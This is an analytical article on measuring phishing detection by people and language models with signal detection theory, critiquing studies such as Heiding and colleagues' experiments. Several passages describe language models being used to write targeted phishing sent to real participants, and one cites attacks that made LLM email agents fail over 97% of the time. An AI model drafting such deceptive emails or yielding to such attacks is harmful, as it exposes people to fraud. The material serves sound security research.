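# Human and language-model screening of fraudulent messages: accuracy, errors and the case for pairing them

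## Fraud screening as a signal-detection problem

Phishing is an attempt to get money, information or access from someone with a message that pretends to be from a trustworthy sender. One definition in *phishing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins "a digital form of social engineering". Social engineering is the wider practice of deceiving people into giving up money, information or access, and it also includes scam texts, fraudulent phone calls and fake investment offers. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular target, such as a payment request that names a real supplier and a real invoice.

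The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Phishing or spoofing (faking the sender's identity) drew the most complaints, 191,561, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), but phishing is not among the ten costliest crime types listed in an IC3 brochure. Investment fraud ranks first at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to divert a payment, at $3 billion. Many of these larger losses presumably began with a deceptive message, but the totals do not show how many.

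Four kinds of screener can catch a fraudulent message. A conventional filter checks the sender, links and wording of every message against rules and against statistics from earlier mail before anyone reads it. Recipients judge whatever the filter lets through, usually in seconds and in the middle of other work. Trained reviewers, often a company's security staff, examine messages that recipients report or that a filter holds back. The newest kind is the language-model classifier, a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) instructed to label a message as fraudulent or legitimate, or to score how suspicious it is.

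Fraudulent messages work on their readers in different ways. *Many phish in the C* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2022) describes mass phishing as tending to stir up greed, fear or pity and to demand immediate action, which leaves the reader no time to cool off. Spear phishing often stirs up no emotion. It imitates routine mail from a boss or colleague, and it succeeds because people with a full inbox open their colleagues' attachments without deliberating. Someone who never falls for a lottery scam may therefore be easily fooled by a fake invoice. Any measure of how well a person detects phishing depends on both the person and the messages, which the attacker chooses.

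Experiments usually ask the screener to judge each message in isolation, with nothing at stake and often with as many fraudulent messages as honest ones. A monitor instead watches a continuing stream of messages, and its alarms lead someone to quarantine a message, stop a payment or open an investigation. Fraud is rare in most such streams, and every false alarm holds up an honest message or takes up a reviewer's time. Embrey and Kaivanto stress that misses also accumulate. If fifty employees each have an independent 3% chance of acting on a phishing email, the chance that at least one of them does so is 78%.

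Human monitors also detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) traces the finding to the Mackworth Clock Task, in which observers watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and caught fewer of them over time; a newer laboratory task produces the same decline within three minutes. Detections can fall because observers have become worse at telling targets from everything else or because they have become less willing to respond. Factory inspectors find fewer faulty items late in a shift, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes this mostly to a change in willingness, adding that the remedies in use would fail if lost ability were the cause. Choosing the right remedy therefore requires measuring ability and willingness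 separately, and signal detection theory is the standard way to do so.

### Four outcomes, two measures

A yes/no judgement about a message has four possible outcomes. Flagging a fraudulent message is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a legitimate message is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of fraudulent messages that the screener flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags. Subtracting each from 1 gives the miss rate and the correct-rejection rate, so the hit and false-alarm rates describe the screener's performance completely.

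Signal detection theory explains the two rates with a simple model. Each message has a position on a single scale of suspiciousness, set by how much evidence of fraud it gives the screener. Legitimate messages vary along this scale, so a bank's genuine security warning scores higher than a lunch invitation. Fraudulent messages vary too, and the most skilful score well within the legitimate range. The two kinds of message therefore have overlapping distributions, which the standard model takes to be normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, with the fraudulent one centred higher on the scale. The screener sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every message above it.

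Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point midway between the centres to the cut-off. Both follow from the observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area under it to the left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula for d′ works because the hit rate gives the cut-off's distance from the centre of the distribution of fraudulent messages, and the false-alarm rate gives its distance from the centre of the distribution of legitimate ones. Together, these determine the distance between the two centres.

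Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case in which the centres lie at 0 and 2 and the cut-off at 0.5. The hit rate is then 93.32% and the false-alarm rate 30.85%, with z values of 1.5 and −0.5. Subtracting gives d′ = 2, as it should, and the second formula gives c = −0.5. The negative sign marks a liberal screener, one that flags on slight evidence. A positive c marks a conservative screener, and at c = 0 the screener leans neither way. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the meaning, so it pays to check before comparing values of c across papers.)

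If the signal-detection model holds, d′ stays the same wherever the cut-off is set. Moving the cut-off raises or lowers the hit and false-alarm rates together, so improving both requires a larger d′.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, combines the effects of a screener's sensitivity, its criterion and the proportion of fraudulent messages in the test. In an invented example, screener A flags 80% of fraudulent messages and 20% of legitimate ones, while screener B flags 62% and 2%. On a test with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate messages, both are 80% accurate.

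Their sensitivities differ widely, however. A has d′ = 1.68 and c = 0, while B has d′ = 2.36 and c = 0.87. B separates fraud from honest mail much better, but loses that advantage because its cut-off is too strict for a test of this kind. If B's cut-off moved to the midpoint, it would catch 88% of the fraud with 12% false alarms and reach 88% accuracy. No change of cut-off could bring A to that level. Adjusting a threshold or an instruction may therefore be enough to fix B, whereas A needs better evidence or a better way of using it.

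The two screeners also stop being tied on accuracy when the share of fraud in the test changes. The table shows their accuracy at different shares, along with that of a third screener that never flags anything.

| Share of fraudulent messages | Screener A | Screener B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 69% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 1% | 80% | 98% | 99% |

Screener A beats screener B on a collection made up mostly of phishing examples, but the same A loses badly to the same B on a collection resembling an ordinary inbox. In the last row, both do worse than a screener that flags nothing. Two studies could therefore rank a person and a language model in opposite orders, without either study being mistaken, because they used different mixes of fraudulent and legitimate messages.

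A hit rate alone does not show how well a screener separates fraud from honest mail, since one that flags everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of fraudulent messages. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the same criticism of vigilance research, where a falling detection rate has long been taken to mean falling sensitivity. Detection can also fall because the criterion has become stricter. The false-alarm rate helps distinguish the two explanations, since it rises when sensitivity falls and drops when the criterion becomes stricter. But if false alarms were close to zero at the start, they have almost no room to drop, and the data can no longer separate the two. This makes it hard to work out why a well-run mail monitor has begun to miss fraud, because such a monitor almost never flags honest mail.

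### The ROC curve and the limits of d′

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes a screener at only one cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. A screener with no sensitivity produces a straight diagonal. The better the screener, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, where a screener would catch all fraud and raise no false alarms.

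Drawing the curve requires graded answers. If people rate messages from 1 (certainly legitimate) to 6 (certainly fraudulent), we can treat every rating above 1 as a flag, then every rating above 2, and so on, which gives five points. A suspicion score from 0 to 100 gives many more. A language-model classifier that returns only a label gives a single point, which doesn't show how the classifier would perform if its operator wanted fewer false alarms.

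The area under the curve (AUC) summarises sensitivity in one number, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that a randomly drawn fraudulent message looks more suspicious to the screener than a randomly drawn legitimate one. Under the standard model, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. One drawback is that the AUC covers the whole curve, including false-alarm rates of 30% or 60% that would be unacceptable in any mail system. Two screeners with the same AUC may therefore differ at the low false-alarm rates where a monitor has to operate.

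AUC has the advantage over d′ of not requiring the two distributions to be equally wide. Equal width is doubtful for fraud, since a collection of phishing may contain both crude mass mailings and careful imitations of a colleague. Suppose that legitimate messages have a standard deviation of 1 and fraudulent ones a standard deviation of 1.5, with centres 2 apart. The formula gives d′ = 1.67 when the cut-off is one unit above the centre of the legitimate messages, 2.00 at two units and 2.33 at three. Only the cut-off has changed, and the AUC is 0.87 in all three cases, but someone comparing the d′ values would conclude that the screener's sensitivity had improved.

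A single pair of rates cannot show whether the equal-width assumption fails, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, but graded answers can. Plotted as z values instead of proportions, the ROC curve should become a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the legitimate messages divided by that of the fraudulent ones. A slope of 1 supports the assumption; in the invented case the slope is 0.67. The check is also worth making for language models, since Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three of them answering factual questions.

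Perfect scores also cause difficulty, because a hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 corresponds to an infinite z. Strong screeners often produce such rates on short tests. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of fraudulent messages for the hit rate and of legitimate messages for the false-alarm rate. The loglinear correction instead adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of messages of each kind, whether or not any rate is extreme. Stanislaw and Todorov judge that the loglinear correction works reasonably well and may be the better of the two.

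Under either rule, d′ then depends on the number of messages in the test. A screener that catches all of 20 fraudulent messages and flags 2 of 20 legitimate ones gets a d′ of 3.24 under the first rule and 3.16 under the second. If it catches all of 200 and flags 20 of 200, the rates are the same but the first rule gives 4.09. Simulations in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the corrections distort d′, and that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task can too. A large d′ from a small test shows little more than that the screener is very good, and a difference between two such values may not reflect a real difference between the screeners.

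### Base rates and precision

The base rate is the share of all screened messages that are fraudulent. It does not enter the formulas for d′ and c, but it largely determines what an alarm is worth. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are in fact fraudulent, and by Bayes' theorem

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. A screener with d′ = 2 and c = 0 catches 84% of fraud and flags 16% of honest mail. If half the messages are fraudulent, its precision is 84%. At a base rate of 1% it is about 5%, so that some nineteen of every twenty alarms are false.

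*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same reasoning to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In its example, a system generates a million log entries a day, of which twenty belong to real intrusions. Even if the detector catches all twenty, the false-alarm rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be genuine. Lowering the hit rate to 70% reduces that share to 58%, whereas raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate when the target is rare.

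Fraudulent email is much more common than that. Cloudflare (2025), a network company that screens mail for its customers, found that an average of 5.6% of the emails it analysed in 2025 were malicious. At that base rate, the screener with d′ = 2 and c = 0 would have a precision of 24%. However, the 5.6% figure depends on Cloudflare's own screening. The share jumped in October, and Cloudflare thought the likely reason was an improved classification system, so at least part of the increase was probably due to the change in classification rather than more fraud.

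The base rate also depends on a screener's place in the chain. Suppose that 5.6% of incoming mail is malicious and that a filter stops 95% of the malicious mail, along with 0.1% of honest messages. About 0.3% of the mail that reaches the inbox is then malicious. Fraud is therefore far rarer in the inbox than in incoming mail, and it is probably harder for recipients to recognise, since the filter has removed the obvious cases.

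People can also screen differently when fraud is rare. In the fake-ID experiments of *You shall not pass*, the proportion of documents that did not match their bearer affected participants' criterion but had no detectable effect on their d′. A person's criterion in a laboratory test where half the messages are phishing may therefore be a poor guide to their criterion at work, where phishing is rarer.

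### Where the criterion should be

Since a screener can often move its criterion, one can ask where it ought to be. The answer comes from comparing expected costs. Flagging a message is worthwhile when the probability that it is fraudulent, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is legitimate, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Each cost here is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for that kind of message. Bayes' theorem turns the comparison into a rule about evidence: flag when the message is more than β times as likely to look this way if fraudulent as if legitimate, with

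β = (odds against fraud) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the equal-width model, a message at distance x from the midpoint has a likelihood ratio whose natural logarithm is d′ times x. The rule "flag when the ratio exceeds β" is then the same as "flag when x exceeds ln(β)/d′", and the best criterion is

c* = ln(β) / d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the same result and note that the effects of base rate and payoffs on the best criterion add together. A low base rate raises the criterion and large losses from misses lower it, so the two effects can cancel out.

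Suppose a screener has d′ = 2 and 1% of messages are fraudulent, so the odds against fraud are 99 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, β is 99, its logarithm is 4.6 and c* is about 2.3. The screener should then flag only messages that are more likely fraudulent than not, which catches about 10% of the fraud. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, β is 1 and c* is 0, and the screener should flag any message with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. The table compares both settings with never flagging, for 10,000 messages, with costs measured in false alarms.

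| | Never flags | c = 2.3 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages caught, of 100 | 0 | 10 | 84 |
| Legitimate messages flagged, of 9,900 | 0 | 5 | 1,571 |
| Precision | none flagged | 67% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 99.05% | 84.13% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 100 | 95 | 1,587 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 99 | 9,900 | about 8,900 | about 3,100 |

If misses and false alarms cost the same, this screener's best setting is barely better than doing nothing. If misses cost much more, the best setting has by far the worst accuracy and a precision of 5%, but it cuts the total cost by two-thirds. Accuracy and precision therefore can't show whether a monitor is well set unless the costs of its mistakes are also known.

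A better screener avoids much of the dilemma. With 1% fraud and equal costs, the best setting catches almost nothing at d′ = 1, about half of the fraud at d′ = 3 and 80% at d′ = 4. A higher d′ also makes the screener less dependent on a correct estimate of the base rate, because the formula divides by d′. At d′ = 2, raising the assumed share of fraud from 1% to Cloudflare's 5.6% still lowers c* from 2.3 to 1.4 and raises the share of fraud caught from a tenth to a third.

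People tend not to move their criterion all the way to the optimum given by the formula. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which listeners told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly naming the high tone. The best criterion was −0.4. Listeners without symptoms of low mood or anxiety averaged −0.13 and those with such symptoms averaged 0.05, both closer to the neutral value of 0 than to the optimum. Locke and Robinson describe such conservatism as common in healthy observers. If it carries over to mail, people will flag too many messages when fraud is rare and both kinds of error are equally serious, and too few when misses are very serious and fraudulent and genuine messages are equally common.

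For monitors, the calculation's weakest assumption is that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in power stations and steel mills that most of them would have lost faith in an alarm that was false half the time. At c = 0, the invented screener's alarms are false 95% of the time. If reviewers stop reading them, the 84% hit rate has no practical benefit, so the harm done by another false alarm includes the genuine alarms that people will ignore because of it. One remedy is to respond to weak alarms with a mild action, such as a warning banner instead of quarantine.

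Another approach is to screen twice, as radiologists learned to do. After a 1949 address drew attention to how often they disagreed about the same X-ray, differing criteria turned out to be partly to blame. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that instructors then told radiologists to go through all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative criterion. Applied to the stream above, the first pass leaves 1,655 of the original 10,000 messages, and 5% of those are fraudulent instead of 1%. The second pass therefore takes less work and starts from better odds, but how much it adds depends on whether the second screener is fooled by the same messages as the first.

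## Direct comparisons of people and language models

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models "sometimes surpassed human detection", though they were often slightly less accurate than people. However, the researchers did not show people and models the same mixture of fraudulent and legitimate messages, ask both the same question, or record hits and false alarms for each. All three steps are needed to find out which screens messages better.

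### The 2023 experiment

Heiding and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could write phishing emails. They recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at a university, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each of them one of four emails aimed at Starbucks customers. The first, the control, was an existing phishing email. GPT-4 wrote the second. The researchers wrote the third using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email look credible and relevant to its target, and the fourth using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad. Recipients who had not clicked a link within three days got the same email again.

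The researchers tested the models separately, giving GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and ChatLLaMA (a chatbot built on a Meta model) the text of 20 emails without the logos and graphics that recipients saw. The set contained the four emails that had gone to recipients, twelve more of the same four kinds, and four legitimate marketing emails from the researchers' own inboxes. No recipient judged the twelve additional emails or the four legitimate ones.

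The researchers counted human recipients who did not click a link as having detected the phishing. The table compares these figures with those for Claude, the best of the four models, which answered both a neutral question about the email's intent and a direct question about how suspicious it was.

| Kind of phishing email | Did not click, all recipients | Did not click, active recipients | Claude, neutral question | Claude, direct question |
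|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 81% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 56% | 25% | 100% |
| V-Triad | 31% | 21% | not given | 100% |
| V-Triad and GPT-4 | 57% | 19% | 25% | 100% |

The two human columns differ because many recipients never responded. Only 77 of the 112 answered the follow-up email about their reward, and the column for active recipients leaves out anyone who neither clicked a link nor answered. For the emails made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad, leaving these people out lowers human "detection" from 57% to 19%. Claude scored 25% on the neutral question, which is much worse than people if unread mail counts as detected and slightly better if it doesn't.

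Claude's figures are no more reliable. Each is based on four emails, so 25% is one email and 75% is three. Heiding and colleagues asked readers to treat the detection results as an indication and called for a larger sample.

### Clicking as a stand-in for detection

Someone who doesn't click a link may have recognised the fraud, but may also have missed the email or had no interest in coffee. Some participants said they rarely check their mail. Someone who clicks may still have had doubts about the email. In this experiment, a footer stated that the email belonged to a research study and that Starbucks had not sent it, so anyone who read the footer could reasonably have thought the link safe. Only one participant mentioned the footer afterwards, so it probably had little effect.

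The larger problem is that the recipients got no legitimate email for comparison, so their false-alarm rate, d′ and criterion cannot be calculated. Sending some genuine marketing and counting clicks again would not have solved this. Not clicking would still count as detecting phishing, so if 15% of recipients clicked the link in a genuine offer, the other 85% would have raised a false alarm. The control phishing email had a "hit rate" of 81%, which would give a d′ of about −0.2. People would appear unable to tell phishing from marketing, although the experiment would have shown only that they ignore most of both.

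The click rate measures how people behave with an email they may not have examined, whereas the models had to examine every email and give a verdict. Click rates are still the right measure for an employer who wants to know how many staff will act on a fraudulent email, because an attacker needs them to click.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding et al., 2024), the journal version of the study, nevertheless kept the human bar in the chart and added another for conventional machine-learning filters, which often reach an accuracy "well above 95%" in other papers. The chart thus combines the models' classifications of 20 emails, the behaviour of people who received one email each, and accuracies from unrelated collections of messages.

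Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues (2026) selected 36 studies of language models and phishing for *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation*, and their subsection comparing models with people relies on two of them. They write that in the first, the 2023 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, models sometimes surpassed people in accuracy, recall (the hit rate) and F1 score, which combines recall with precision. That experiment could not usefully measure people's precision, because recipients who see only phishing cannot raise a false alarm. The review also omits Heiding and colleagues' remark that the models were often slightly less accurate than people. For the second study, a comparison of small models by Chang and colleagues, the review repeats the statement that models sometimes outperform people but gives no human figures.

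A more recent paper, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), makes a similar comparison with the opposite result. It reports human susceptibility of about 9% to 20% in simulated phishing campaigns and failure rates above 97% for language-model email agents. The human range comes from ordinary campaigns, while the 97% comes from instructions chosen to make the models fail, so the gap has little to do with the relative ability of people and models.

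### Asking directly about suspicion

The most striking result of the 2023 test was how much Claude's performance depended on the question. Claude recognised one of the four emails written by GPT-4 when the researchers asked what the email's intent was, and all four when they asked how likely it was that the email was suspicious. The human result appears in the chart for the neutral question about intent, so the finding that models were often slightly less accurate than people probably applies to models that had not been asked about fraud.

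A direct question might raise a model's d′ or merely lower its criterion. Bard's criterion seemed to fall. When the researchers kept repeating the question in the same conversation, Bard often raised its estimate by 10 to 20 points each time, and it eventually called even benign emails certainly suspicious.

The neutral question also measures something different from detection. One of the emails written by GPT-4 tells members of a university that a station will close for two weeks in July and that the shuttle bus will run longer hours, and refers them to the shuttle's webpage for the timetable. A model that calls this a notice about transport has described it correctly, and nothing in the wording shows that the sender is dishonest. Yet Claude's score on the direct question implies that it flagged the notice as suspicious. The test would need genuine university announcements to show whether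 Claude was responding to something in this email or would have flagged any such notice, but its four legitimate emails were a privacy-policy update from a fitness app, a financial newsletter, an advertisement for a cocktail and a welcome message from Starbucks.

The same group repeated the test with five newer models in the third quarter of 2024 and reported the results in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The test again used 20 emails: five spam emails, five phishing emails written by human experts, five written by an AI tool and five legitimate emails. When asked directly whether the emails were suspicious, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all fifteen fraudulent emails and none of the legitimate ones. The researchers concluded that the direct question improved detection without increasing false alarms.

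That conclusion is too general for their own results, because Mistral's model raised many false alarms when asked directly. For Claude, five legitimate emails are too few to support it. A screener that flags 45% of legitimate emails still has a 5% chance of passing five in a row, so the test could have missed a large rise in false alarms. The two tests do suggest that when nobody has asked a model about fraud, its failure to mention fraud is weak evidence about whether it could have recognised it.

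People, too, are presumably more attentive when asked to look for something suspicious than when going through their inbox, which is why Heiding and colleagues chose the two questions. But the recipients in both experiments were not asked to look, and the researchers had told them to expect marketing. The direct question therefore gives a model a hint that the people whose clicks it is compared with did not have. This may be realistic for a mail filter, since its operator can ask about fraud every time, but an assistant that summarises someone's inbox is in a position more like the recipients'.

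### The larger test of 2024 models

The human experiment in the 2026 paper followed the earlier design. An automated tool searched the web for information about the participants and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a personal email to each person in two of the four groups. Of the 101 participants, 12% clicked the link in the control email, 54% in an email written by human experts, 54% in the fully automated emails and 56% in automated emails that a person could correct. The researchers again counted not clicking a link as human detection.

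An accident in this experiment suggests that clicking is an imperfect measure of judgement. The experts' email should have had a link only on the words "list of available projects", but in 11 of the 24 copies the link also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked it, compared with five of the other 13. Heiding and colleagues note that the difference may be due to chance with so few people, but they also suggest that the larger block of linked text may have drawn more attention. If so, the larger link reduced human "detection", measured as not clicking, from 62% to 27%.

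The model test was much larger than before, with 381 emails, of which 363 were phishing and only 18 were legitimate. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each email's sender address, subject line and text. Each model rated how likely the email was to be suspicious, from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a rating of 50 or more as a flag. Of the phishing emails, 51 were the automated ones that had gone to participants. Another 250 came from the same tool, which used five models to write to 50 invented people. The rest were 53 ordinary phishing emails from archives and an inbox, and nine written by human experts.

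The table gives the share of each kind of email that each of the two models flagged. GPT-4o's d′ values are calculated from its hit rate on each kind of phishing and its false-alarm rate on the 18 legitimate emails.

| Kind of email | Number | GPT-4o flagged | GPT-4o's d′ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | – | 0% |
| AI-written, sent to real people | 51 | 15% | 0.2 | 100% |
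| By Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for invented people | 50 | 2% | −0.8 | 100% |
| By o1-preview, for invented people | 50 | 4% | −0.5 | 100% |
| By GPT-4o, for invented people | 50 | 14% | 0.1 | 100% |
| By Llama 3.1, for invented people | 50 | 22% | 0.4 | 100% |
| By GPT-3.5, for invented people | 50 | 50% | 1.2 | 100% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 69% | 1.7 | 81% |
| By human experts | 9 | 55% | 1.4 | 100% |

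The paper's headline figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a "detection accuracy" of 97.25%, is a hit rate, the share of phishing emails it flagged (353 of 363). Its accuracy over all 381 emails was 97.4%, but this means little because flagging every email would have given 95.3%.

The figure also depends on the mix of phishing emails tested. One tool produced 301 of the 363 from a single prompt template, and Claude caught all 301. It often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion. The researchers sent their emails from their own domain, so hundreds of correct verdicts may rest on the same clue, which would make them equivalent to only a few independent ones. Claude missed ten of the 53 ordinary phishing emails, the most varied category.

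Heiding and colleagues found it odd that Claude did worse on everyday phishing than on the experts' carefully written emails, and took this as a sign of how uncertain the behaviour of language models still is. A simpler explanation may be that part of the everyday category comes from a 2007 collection that contains spam as well as phishing, and a model could reasonably rate some unwanted advertising as not very suspicious. Because these emails are old, the models may also have seen some of them in training. That should have made them easier to detect, so the researchers infer from the lower hit rate that memory was not the main way Claude detected phishing. Claude detected all nine of the experts' emails, but a perfect score on so small a sample is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 72%.

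The result for false alarms is weaker still. If a screener correctly passes all 18 legitimate emails, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, and using Cloudflare's estimate that 5.6% of mail is malicious, Claude's precision would be about 27% instead of 100%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 legitimate emails without a false alarm, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. The researchers justify the small number by saying they were mainly interested in hit rates across different kinds of phishing, and they recommend balanced collections for future work. But they also describe the false-alarm rate as critical for deployment, and 18 emails are too few to establish it.

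This uncertainty also affects d′. With the loglinear correction for perfect scores, Claude's overall d′ is 3.8. If its true false-alarm rate were 15%, d′ would be 2.9 overall and about 1.9 for ordinary phishing alone. Claude would still be a good screener at these lower values, but it may have been no better than a careful person at recognising ordinary phishing.

GPT-4o's overall detection rate hides large differences between types of phishing. It caught about a quarter of all 363 phishing emails, but its rate was 69% for ordinary phishing, not far behind Claude, and only 15% for the AI-written emails aimed at real people. Its d′ ranges from −0.8 to 1.7 depending on who wrote the email. The negative value more likely reflects the small sample than a tendency to find phishing less suspicious than legitimate mail, because GPT-4o's average suspicion rating was slightly higher for the emails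 written by Claude (24) than for legitimate mail (22). GPT-4o flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails, and if it had flagged only one, every d′ in the table would be about 0.4 higher.

Heiding and colleagues note that a lower threshold would have caught more of these emails. However, it could not have helped much where d′ is only 0.2. Under the equal-width model, a screener with that sensitivity and a criterion at the midpoint catches 54% of phishing emails and flags 46% of legitimate ones. The paper reports only averages and the results at a threshold of 50, although the ratings would have allowed a full ROC curve for each model and each kind of email. Those curves would have shown how much of GPT-4o's failure was due to the threshold.

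The 51 emails sent to real participants come closest to a comparison on identical messages. About 55% of the recipients clicked the link, while Claude flagged every email and GPT-4o flagged about one in seven. If every recipient who didn't click had recognised the fraud, people would have caught about 45%, which is less than Claude and more than GPT-4o. A general claim that language models catch more fraud than people, or less, would therefore be wrong for one of these two models. The recipients saw no genuine emails from the researchers, so it is unknown how many genuine invitations they would also have ignored.

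Whether the models save more money than they cost also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which the paper's test measured least well. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with models available in 2025 costs between $3.36 and $8.94. If few clicks lead to a loss, they calculate that phishing must make up between 0.69% and 2.56% of emails for the averted losses to exceed that cost. Their formula has no term for false alarms. If each false alarm took one minute of an employee's time at $34.55 an hour, the American wage that the paper uses for attackers, a false-alarm rate of 1% would add almost $6 per 1,000 emails, about as much as the screening itself. A rate of 15% would add about $86.

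### People and classifiers on the same messages

Two studies from 2026 gave people and machines the same messages, including legitimate ones, but the machines were conventional classifiers. The smaller study, *Evaluating Human and Machine Confidence in Phishing Email Detection* (Jain, Dhar and colleagues, 2026), used ten phishing and ten legitimate emails written by ChatGPT. The best of the older machine-learning methods did about as well as the majority vote of the human participants. The published scores for one of them, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), imply that it caught eight of the ten phishing emails and flagged four of the ten legitimate ones. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a typical voter, so this result is weak evidence of how one person would compare with the software.

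*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better human baseline. The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 to draft emails for an invented energy company, mostly in pairs of one legitimate and one phishing email with the same topic and tone, such as a real and a fraudulent payroll notice. They edited the drafts and removed those that were ambiguous for the wrong reasons, such as a misspelt domain, which left 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails. Thirty people took a short course on nine warning signs and a quiz, then labelled every email.

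The participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.3, so the participants leaned slightly towards judging an email legitimate, even though nearly half the emails were fraudulent and the researchers had just taught them what to look for. Recipients at work have neither advantage, so these figures probably overstate how well they would do with similar emails in an inbox.

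The participants' errors are consistent with a single scale of suspiciousness. Winokur and colleagues counted how many of six features each email had, including links, urgent wording, an outside sender and requests for personal information. Each additional feature raised the odds of a correct verdict on phishing by nearly half and lowered the odds of a correct verdict on legitimate mail by about a third. Human sensitivity also varied with the email's topic, as GPT-4o's varied with the writer. The d′ calculated from the published rates was about 0.9 for emails about physical access and security and about 2.5 for those about shared documents. However, some topics had only two phishing emails, and the researchers found no significant overall effect of topic on accuracy.

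Winokur and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same emails, testing them each time on a tenth of the collection held out from training. The table compares the human participants with the two methods that used both the text and the listed features. The classifiers' false-alarm rates are calculated from their published accuracy and hit rates.

| Screener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
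|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 11% | 1.9 |
| Logistic regression | 77% | about 12% | 1.9 |
| Random forest | 96% | about 3% | 3.6 |

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, did almost exactly as well as the people, while the random forest did far better. However, the classifiers had an advantage because they learned from about 130 labelled emails from the same collection, whereas the participants never found out whether their verdicts were right. A random forest was 96% accurate when it used only the text, but 75% accurate when it used only the listed features. Its advantage over the participants may therefore come partly from patterns of wording that ChatGPT and its editors left in the phishing versions, which would not help it detect phishing from another source.

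Neither of these studies had a language model judge the emails, and the tests of newer models had no human participants. In *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), three language models (Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of Gemini) caught about 94% of phishing emails on average, with an average precision of about 68%. Since roughly half the emails were phishing, these figures imply that the models wrongly flagged about 42% of the legitimate emails. These averages give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.7.

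The models' hit rate was 94%, compared with 75% for the people in the NEST-Phish study, mostly because the models used a looser criterion and flagged email more readily. If a screener with the models' d′ of 1.8 flagged only 11% of legitimate mail, as those people did, it would catch about 72% of the phishing. The models' higher hit rate is therefore no evidence of higher sensitivity. The similar values of d′ do not show that people and models are equally good either, because the two studies used different emails.

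Language models also tend to flag too much when they screen scam texts. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested GPT-5 and several other models on more than 175,000 scam messages and over 230,000 benign conversations. It found that the models recognised scams well but often flagged harmless messages, and it judged none of them ready for deployment. The benign conversations were general chat, which should be easier to recognise as harmless than a genuine warning from a bank. A test this large can reveal false alarms that a test of 18 emails would probably miss.

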